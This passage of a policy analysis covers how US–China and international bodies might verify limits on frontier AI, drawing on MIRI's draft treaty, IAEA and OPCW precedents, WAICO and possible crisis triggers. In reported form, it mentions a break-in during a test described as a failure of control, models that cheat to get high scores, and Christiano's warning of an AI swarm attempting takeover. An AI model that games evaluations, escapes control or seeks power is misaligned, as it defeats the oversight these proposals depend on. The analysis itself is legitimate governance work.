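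The draft would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and an important idea could come from any of them. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

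The research ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. Inspectors can count chips and compare the total with factory records, but they have no similar way to check for banned research. Even if the ban only stopped open publication and drove away most funding and most law-abiding scientists, it would still slow progress. The limits on chips would then stay effective for longer, though probably not for the decades that Scher and colleagues want to allow for.

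### Two governments in charge

The revised draft gives most of the power to an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to everything the council does. A technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, it could tighten the training thresholds for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same training thresholds but would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote.

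The choice matters most when one of the two powers is under suspicion. Under the revised draft, an inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States could apparently each veto inspections on their own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared sites, and would probably treat the other's veto as strong evidence of guilt. But finding hidden projects would then depend on how well each government could spy on the other, roughly as it does without an agreement.

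Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China for a practical reason. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They expect most other countries to follow if these two agree. Only members could own large clusters, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone else, though outsiders could still rent monitored chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

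MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path to the agreement. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels, share information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. Later they would test verification methods together and negotiate binding limits, and other countries would join. The incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 is part of the second step, but neither has promised to announce its training runs.

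### Force against holdouts

Members would use sanctions and visa bans against a country that kept trying to build superintelligence. If these failed, Article XII would let any member sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. That member would have to explain its action publicly, limit civilian harm where practical, and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

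A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and it would remain a possible target afterwards.

Scher and colleagues defend these provisions by arguing that governments already use force this way, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. They think an open threat would deter more reliably than a vague one, and that written rules would make abuse easier to identify. But Iran is as poor a precedent here as it is for MAIM, because a holdout might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT and built a bomb despite sanctions.

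The rules against abuse are also weak against the United States and China, the countries they most need to restrain. The council would review each attack, but either country could presumably block any finding against itself. A smaller country has good reason to worry that a great power might bomb its chip industry on thin evidence and justify the attack as protection. Publishing the evidence would help, though it might also expose the spies who gathered it.

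### The proposals to slow down

Employees of AI companies have made a much milder proposal. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter they published on 28 July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

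The open letter attracted unusually senior support. Its signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs his own company. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 in early August. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Competitors thus agreed that they might need a way to slow or stop AI development, but their endorsement committed them to little because the letter doesn't require any company to use one.

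Notebookcheck, a technology site, describes the goal as a "verifiable brake". Such a brake might be harder to check than MIRI's ban, since a model's training either exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP or did not. The pace of automated development, by contrast, depends on how much research AI systems do inside a company and how much they speed it up. To measure this, an inspector would need to see computing budgets and research records, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

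Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

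The three steps need different checks. An outside evaluator inside Anthropic could observe a training run as it happened, provided the company gave them full access and did not control what they could report. Coordination across the industry would require each company to know that its competitors were slowing down too. Altman said after the Hugging Face break-in that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but a company that does so alone can expect to lose customers. American companies could at least ask their government to enforce a common limit. No government has authority over both the United States and China, so the third step would need verification between states, much as MIRI's agreement does.

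Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead, which China would probably see as a reason to distrust the offer. MIRI's draft avoids that problem by stopping both sides, but the United States would have to give up its lead altogether.

### Whether the limits would still work

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they warn that new methods could weaken it. Its thresholds are based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If training has kept getting three times more efficient each year, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. DeepSeek used roughly that much for R1, which Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier. Negotiators could set a lower limit, but enforcing it would require finding even smaller clusters.

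A bigger problem is what existing models can do. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that just running the models available then was unlikely to bring superintelligence much closer. By July 2026, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the employees' letter. If they are right, a ban on large training runs would leave the automated researchers at work. The research restrictions would cover these systems' work, but inspectors would have to monitor how people use existing models to enforce those restrictions. Scher and colleagues wanted an early halt partly to avoid such intrusive checks, so their argument for acting quickly is stronger than it was a year ago, although their draft is probably less adequate.

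Some people would also object that the draft is too permissive because members keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could start a dangerous project quickly. If everyone destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, and others would have time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has.

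### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Under the draft, people would still miss out on improvements that stronger general-purpose models might bring, including in medicine. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors. All these losses would grow with the length of the halt, and the group is preparing for one that might last decades. They think a five-year pause could reduce the danger considerably but might not give researchers enough time to learn how to control superintelligence.

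Several companies hope to finish safety research sooner by having AI do it. Scher and colleagues reply that AI good enough to solve the problem may itself be dangerous, and that less capable AI may not solve it. That is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it could still work, and a government that thought it had a reasonable chance might prefer a short pause to MIRI's open-ended one.

The agreement would also give governments new powers to track scientists and supervise private data centres. An authoritarian government might use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present race is more dangerous, because a company that controlled superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This answer will persuade mainly those who think superintelligence is near. Others will think the agreement accepts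 certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger.

The agreement would also concentrate power among states. The council could amend it for everyone by consensus of its members, which at first means the United States and China. Other countries could make recommendations, but the council could ignore them. The 15-member version would give other countries votes, but the United States and China would have to agree to a council whose majority could overrule them.

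### Political will

In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues still say the political will for their agreement does not exist. MIRI replies that governments often reject a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly makes it possible, and that a prepared text would then save time.

The text would help, but inspectors and equipment would also have to be ready. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices built into chips to need another two to five years of development, and would rely on people in data centres until then. The gradual path that MIRI describes could build this capacity, but it would also let companies keep training larger models until the binding limits took effect, and the case for a halt rests on the danger of waiting.

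## The case for an international inspection agency

MIRI's draft and the proposals for mutual checks leave the US and China to decide what counts as a violation. Supporters of an international agency want a permanent body that any state can join, with its own inspectors. They argue that an AI accident can harm countries that don't build frontier AI. Yet Kenya, for example, has no part in the US-China dialogue and cannot check what the two governments tell each other.

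An agency would also save a lot of negotiation. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, far too many for each pair to arrange its own inspections. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties among more states, an institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, partly because governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral staff's findings as politically motivated. However, these figures only show which arrangements negotiators chose and don't measure which inspectors detected more violations.

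The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts how the idea became popular in 2023, when three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" and UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported it. In 2025, the journalist Maria Ressa announced a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. The call's central argument, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (2025), is that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, wanted governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). In December 2026, no such agreement appeared close.

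### What the September declaration asks for

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a one-page declaration published by the President of the Republic of Finland. Its 22 original signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

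The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory tests before deployment, and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

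The phrase "enable verification" could mean publishing test methods or sending inspectors into laboratories. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that the declaration is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, although Guterres welcomed it. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at the launch, nor did Japan or South Korea.

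Requiring tests before deployment would also not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during a test. An agency would therefore need rules for training and testing as well as release.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others exchange views. The Tribune reports that the scientific panel saw an "unravelling" of existing safeguards in the Hugging Face incident. The panel could help an inspection agency decide what to look for, but neither body can demand documents from a company or send anyone into a data centre.

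### How the IAEA reaches a judgement

The IAEA combines three kinds of information, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes in detail. The first is what a state reports about itself. Staff at each nuclear facility count and measure their material, and the agency receives a list giving its type, quantity, form and location. The agency then checks whether the figures add up:

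$$\text{missing material} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$$

A plant that began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg should have 520 kg left. If it has only 517 kg, the agency has to work out whether the missing 3 kg is a measurement error or a sign that someone has taken material.

The agency also collects its own evidence through inspections, samples, cameras and seals. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It gathers further information from news reports, scientific papers, its own databases and other governments. Roughly once a year, analysts compare all of this for each country. A state can falsify one set of records fairly easily, but making false records agree with samples, trade figures and satellite pictures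 is much harder.

If staff at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) think a state has broken its agreement, the decision passes to governments. The director general informs the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The board can tell the state to correct the problem, and it reports non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

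The agency went through all these steps with North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared waste sites, which North Korea would not let the inspectors visit. In April 1993, less than a year after the first inspection, the board reported the case to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalty, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had found the problem early, but governments couldn't agree on a response that would stop the programme.

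### Which of its tools could work for AI

Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools one at a time, without taking a position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, Krawec asks how difficult the technology would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want to use it, and how soon they could start. Krawec rates the feasibility of three worked cases as high, medium and low.

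A version of the IAEA's Open Source Information System received the highest rating. The system searches the internet for material about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item with details such as country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production, and uses AI to predict its relevance. Analysts then correct the tags and discard what they don't need, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. A similar database for AI could cover model releases, patents, company announcements and chip shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies.

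Krawec gave voluntary reports a medium rating. Some states give the IAEA information their agreements don't require, such as how much uranium ore concentrate they export, or report every few months instead of once a year. AI developers already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add summaries of the computing power they used, known cases of misuse, and detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These additions would depend on the companies' goodwill, although Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them.

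The low rating went to a hardware inventory. A data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems, and send the list confidentially to an inspection authority. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to work soon, because no international authority can demand such a list.

These ratings measure how easy a tool is to start using, not how much cheating it would reveal. A public database is easy to build, but a government running a secret project will try to keep that project out of the news. The hardware inventory would be far more useful to an inspector. It would also be simpler in one respect than a nuclear inventory, because people can count chips exactly but can only measure uranium to within some error.

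The rating may also be too low. A national government can order companies to list their hardware without waiting for an international authority, as Malaysia plans to do for imported chips. An agency could then collect the lists from governments, much as the IAEA receives accounts of nuclear material through national authorities.

### What the chemical weapons inspectorate adds

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague may be a better model for dealing with private companies. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention with about 100 inspectors, who routinely visit ordinary chemical plants as well as government sites. Like chemical companies, most AI developers are private and have trade secrets to protect.

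The convention gives each member the unusually strong right to request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The accused government may cover sensitive equipment, but it can't refuse the visit. Only the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron.

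Some proponents of an AI agency want it to have automatic triggers for inspections. The agency would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unexplained anomaly would lead to an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would help small countries that are afraid to accuse large ones. But the members would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly, and a trigger sensitive enough to catch a hidden training run might also lead to an inspection of a new hospital data centre.

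Inspectors would be harder to recruit for AI than for chemistry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Salaries for 100 inspectors would cost $8 million to $13 million a year at IAEA and OPCW rates, or $50 million at the bottom of the industry range. Governments could easily afford that, but they might be reluctant to pay inspectors more than their own ministers earn.

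The OPCW also makes most of its staff leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people. A similar limit at an AI inspection agency would at least bring in people with recent knowledge, but many departing inspectors would probably join the companies they had inspected. The agency could forbid this for a few years, but it would then have to pay even higher salaries.

### Direct and indirect checks

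An agency could inspect laboratories itself or check the work of national regulators, which Harack and colleagues call direct and indirect verification. They take no position on which would be better, or on whether AI agreements need an international institution. But they say institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits whether each country has proper safety laws and a regulator able to enforce them, rather than inspecting every airline. An AI agency could similarly check whether Brazil, for example, had turned international standards into Brazilian law and whether its regulator had the staff to apply them. Another method is peer review, in which states send experts to assess each other. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money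 laundering, does this and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat those countries with more caution, so the listing hurts them even though the organisation cannot fine anybody.

Harack and colleagues expect inspected states to prefer indirect checks, because a domestic regulator can keep their most valuable secrets from foreigners. The state doing the checking will prefer direct checks, because they produce more reliable information. Aviation regulators have an incentive to be honest, since a country whose airlines crash loses passengers. An AI regulator, however, might be protecting a project its own government wanted to hide. Indirect checks therefore seem good enough for safety rules that most countries would like to follow anyway, but not for a limit that a major power is tempted to break.

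### Six bodies that could do the checking

The candidates are at very different stages. The start-up times below are rough estimates, based where possible on how long similar bodies have taken.

| Body | Status in December 2026 | Legal powers | Access | Staff | Likely start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New UN agency | A proposal | None until states agree a treaty | Whatever the treaty grants | None | Three to five years |
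| Direct checks between states | No agreement on inspections | None | National intelligence only | Government engineers and analysts | Under a year after signing, if the equipment exists |
| Network of national AI institutes | Formed in 2024 | Few, and different in each country | Mostly by agreement with developers | Specialists at each institute | Months for shared tests |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement signed, and China has ratified it | No known inspection powers | None known | Leadership unsettled in August | Years, if members wanted inspections |
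| EU AI Office | Operating | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers | Models on the EU market | More than 100 people | Already at work in the EU |
| Private auditors | Operating | None | By contract | Small specialist teams | Weeks or months |

A UN agency would have the broadest membership but would take the longest to create. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect more than four years after it was signed. By contrast, American and Soviet inspectors began their visits under the INF Treaty seven months after the two leaders signed it. Two governments that want inspections can organise them quickly because they don't have to set up a new organisation or wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty.

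An agency could start some of its work before its treaty takes effect. The treaty banning nuclear tests has never entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But its signatories set up a preparatory organisation, which has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring facilities. A preparatory body for AI could similarly collect chip records and train inspectors while governments argued about the treaty. It could not make anyone admit those inspectors, just as the nuclear-test organisation cannot carry out on-site inspections until its treaty takes effect.

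National AI institutes could provide specialists for an inspection agency. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. The institutes can compare test methods and evaluate the same model together. But they mostly depend on developers' consent to test models, and China was not a founding member. The network is therefore better suited to setting common standards among friendly countries than to checking rivals.

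The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the six. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which gives American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe a strong reason to comply. But the office cannot inspect military projects, and it has little power over models that companies keep for their own use outside Europe. Other governments might resist letting one region's regulator inspect for the whole world.

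Private auditors can start fastest because non-profit groups such as METR already test models for developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. An auditor based inside a laboratory could learn more than a UN inspector who visited twice a year. But a developer can restrict what an auditor sees or publishes, or hire a different one next time. A law that required audits and protected auditors who reported unfavorable findings would remove much of this weakness, and an international agency could then license the auditors.

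### China's new organisation

China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). The ministry's account does not mention inspections.

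A council of members will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's priorities as helping countries develop AI skills, matching technology suppliers with buyers, and supporting the UN. WAICO had 37 members by August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a Chinese briefing in November put the number of founding members at 38 and announced that China had ratified the agreement.

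WAICO's council can create new subsidiary bodies, so it could in theory add an inspectorate. But the United States is not a member and is very unlikely to open its laboratories to an organisation based in Shanghai. Most members have little advanced AI to inspect. WAICO is more likely to matter by spreading technical standards and giving developing countries help that does not depend on the West. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will shape its standards or adopt Chinese ones.

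Some governments want to belong to both camps. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa joined WAICO and also signed the September declaration. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two months later he signed the call for a UN-backed institution. Guterres also supported both, telling the Shanghai conference that "Every nation needs a seat at the table." It makes sense for a country without frontier AI to join both until it is clear which one will matter.

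### One agency or several

The Carnegie Endowment doubts that any single institution could govern AI. It expects a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping bodies with no central authority, like the one for climate change. There, scientists assess the evidence in one body, governments negotiate in another, and separate funds pay for projects. For AI, different bodies would assess the science, set standards, share the benefits and deal with security threats.

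This would let each task have suitable members. A scientific panel needs experts from around the world, while a group that handles secret evidence about a dangerous model may have to be small. Governments could also start with informal arrangements instead of waiting for a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024 that a scientific body would come first and that agreement on security would be the hardest to reach. Both predictions have held up well so far.

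It also warned of gaps, duplication and "forum shopping", in which a government that dislikes one body's rules turns to another. Forum shopping is a nuisance when the bodies only give advice, but it could ruin verification. Suppose the EU's AI Office found a Chinese model unsafe and a WAICO committee approved it. A government that wanted to keep using the model could cite the committee's approval.

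A division of labour could still work if one body had the final say on compliance. National institutes and auditors might do most of the testing, and governments might keep the chip records. The international agency would then compare the evidence, as the IAEA does with its three streams, and send its own inspectors where the sources conflicted. It would need far fewer people than an agency that did everything. Krawec suggests starting even smaller, with a research programme on verification within an existing organisation, such as the AI partnership run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

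### Whether the nuclear comparison fails

Critics say that AI differs too much from nuclear technology for an agency like the IAEA to work. The Carnegie Endowment stresses that AI spreads much more easily. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use.

Chemical and nuclear inspectors already deal with materials that have both civilian and military uses. Phosgene was a chemical weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, and the OPCW inspects plants that produce it. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb. Inspectors largely compare quantities with declarations, so they rarely have to decide what a scientist intends. They could do the same with chips and training runs if a treaty set a compute threshold. The "capability thresholds" in the September declaration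 would be much harder to inspect, because an inspector would have to judge whether a model was dangerous, and the developer's experts could dispute every test.

AI also changes faster than the rules of an international organisation usually do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. After the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. The agency's board took until 1997 to approve a new protocol that gave inspectors wider access, and each state could still decide whether to accept it. An AI agency would need the power to change its technical rules without a new treaty, so its members would have to agree in advance to rules they had not yet seen.

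An AI agency also could not easily copy the incentives behind nuclear inspections. The Carnegie Endowment points out that countries accepted strict conditions for nuclear technology because they had no other supplier, whereas the United States and China compete to supply AI.

The Carnegie Endowment also called the danger from advanced AI theoretical, which was fairer in 2024 than it is now. The Hugging Face break-in was a real but limited failure of control, and it helped persuade 20 governments to call for an institution. But the two largest powers are still in a race, which was the Carnegie Endowment's other reason for doubting that a treaty was possible.

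The weakest part of the comparison is that the IAEA works mostly in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to open, and the agency has no general right to examine their weapons programmes. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for checking that frontier AI does not spread to new countries, but a poor one for limits on the United States and China, which could also veto Security Council action if the agency reported them.

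A finding by neutral inspectors might still influence other governments, investors and the public, but a great power can ignore it. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later.

The two powers may find a more modest kind of agency useful. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could test each other's models in a data centre controlled by a neutral country or an international institution. Both sides would monitor the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. An agency with no power to punish anyone could run the data centre, and both governments might trust the agency more because it lacked that power. But the operators would have to keep out both countries' best hackers, and as of 2025 nobody had publicly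 shown how to do that.

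## What events would make governments want verification

Every approach described so far, except relying on a technological lead, needs the US and Chinese governments to accept checks that neither has yet agreed to. Many supporters expect some event to change both governments' minds. In the payoff model, that event would have to convince both that mutual restraint is better than a race, while leaving each worried that the other might cheat. If it frightened only one government, the other would still prefer to race.

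A disaster might make governments want verification. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicts that fatal mistakes with military AI "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Both may be right, since Liao is making a prediction and Miotti a recommendation. Other events might also lead to verification, and the limits that followed would depend heavily on which event came first.

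### Five possible triggers

The times in the last column are rough estimates. They assume that China stays six or seven months behind the United States.

| Event | What governments might limit | Who would probably ask first | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious accident | The kind of test or training that caused it | Legislators and the victims' governments | Unknown, and none if nobody can switch the system off |
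| A deliberate attack using AI | The release of models that help attackers | Security agencies in both countries | None for published models, about six months for newer capabilities |
| A measured capability threshold | Training or release above the threshold | Government AI institutes and outside testers | Months or more, if the threshold is low enough |
| AI research that speeds itself up | The computing power that AI researchers may use | Laboratory staff and scientists | A year or two beforehand, perhaps only weeks afterwards |
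| A rival's sudden lead | The leader's largest training runs | The government that is behind | Four to 12 months if the lead needs a new data centre, otherwise very little |

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Governments would probably restrict whatever caused it, for instance by requiring companies to disconnect such systems from the internet during tests. Companies could follow that rule and still build everything they had planned, and each government could enforce it at home, so a treaty would seem unnecessary. Governments would seek a limit on capability only if the accident suggested that careful engineering was not enough.

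The Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 is a fairly close precedent. Five months later, states adopted a convention that obliges members to warn each other of accidents whose radiation could cross borders. A second convention, in 1994, had countries review each other's reports on reactor safety. Neither convention restricts how many reactors a country may build or sends inspectors to them.

Even a far worse accident might not be enough. In August 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of an insufficient policy response at 78% if AI killed more than a million people before 2050, on a page called *Forecasting AI Futures*. Only 34 people had answered, and they may not all have meant the same thing by "insufficient".

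China trails the United States in AI by about seven months, according to the estimate used by Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, so joining a pause would mean giving up a realistic chance of winning the AI race. People who imagine an accident leading to a treaty often assume a much larger gap. In a workshop scenario in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, news coverage builds support for an international pause, and the United States leads the world towards a ban on training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China resists at first, even though it is at least five years behind in this scenario.

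An agreement that governments reached out of fear would also have to last after the fear faded. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none has terms for deciding when its goal has been met and it can end. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. A government may be more willing to accept inspectors if it knows when it can reconsider the agreement.

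Terrorist attacks could lead the two governments to cooperate. Neither wants terrorists to have a model that can help them make a biological weapon, and neither would have to slow its own research to prevent that. The resulting limits would be a form of non-proliferation, and might cover both the release of models and the companies that make DNA to order.

If a state carried out the attack, its victim would be more likely to retaliate than to propose a treaty, and an accident that looked like an attack could have the same effect.

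Governments could agree on a trigger for restrictions in advance instead of waiting for harm. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty that would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would decide when that had happened. A government that doubts the danger might still sign, since it would expect the restrictions never to take effect.

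Such a treaty would need inspectors from the start, because someone has to detect when a model reaches the threshold. It is the only one of the five triggers that requires checks before governments are frightened. The country whose model crossed it first would also have a strong reason to dispute the inspectors' finding.

How much warning others get depends on what developers need to cross the threshold. If they need a new data centre, others have until it is built to react. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one allows 12 months. There may be no outward sign if developers only need a better algorithm.

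### When AI speeds up its own development

Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises three lectures he gave in November. Christiano expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two, as it begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly one in two.

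Christiano therefore wants to slow AI development now, to allow time to build the security and governance needed for a sharper slowdown later. He also says that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat to get high scores. That is a problem for a treaty with a capability threshold, because inspectors would have to rely on scores.

In this scenario, most calls for limits would come from people who can see the research. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that upcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act.

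Warnings from American AI companies that AI will soon design its own successors may not persuade the Chinese government. Officials who cannot examine the companies' research records might suspect American executives of exaggerating to make China hesitate. The warnings also make winning the AI race look more valuable. A president who hears them could decide to negotiate, or to speed up development by giving the laboratories more electricity.

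The estimates of time also differ most here. Christiano's estimate of a year or two is for the time before improvement accelerates sharply. Abecassis's estimate of "days or weeks" is for how long an AI system might then take to become superintelligent. Governments that waited for the acceleration to begin might not have time to train any inspectors.

### Fear of a rival's lead

A government that suddenly fell behind would have good reason to ask for limits, which the government in the lead would have good reason to refuse. Governments that have fallen behind have often chosen to compete harder. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States created the space agency NASA and a new military research agency within a year. The two sides held talks in Geneva in late 1958 on preventing surprise attacks, but these ended after about six weeks without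 an agreement.

Governments might also want verification if one state attacked or threatened another over its AI advances. In September 2025, a question on a small play-money market, *AI Warning Signs*, gave a 59% chance of this happening before 2030. Few people had bet on it, so the figure is weak evidence, but the scenario is close to what MAIM's supporters recommend.

An agreement would be more likely if both governments feared the other's lead at the same time, which could happen if neither could tell who was ahead. In June 2026, Metaculus users expected the American lead on 1 January 2027 to be about two months on each of three sets of tests, well below Finke's seven. With a gap that small, one good model could change who was ahead. In McGuire's history of arms control, treaties mostly preserved an existing parity, which suggests that this would be a better time to negotiate than after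 either side had a clear lead.

### What earlier crises produced

Several scares in nuclear history led governments to act, though at very different speeds. The checks that followed did not always apply to the country that had caused the alarm.

| Event | What followed | Delay | Who accepted new inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A US–Soviet hotline | Eight months | Nobody |
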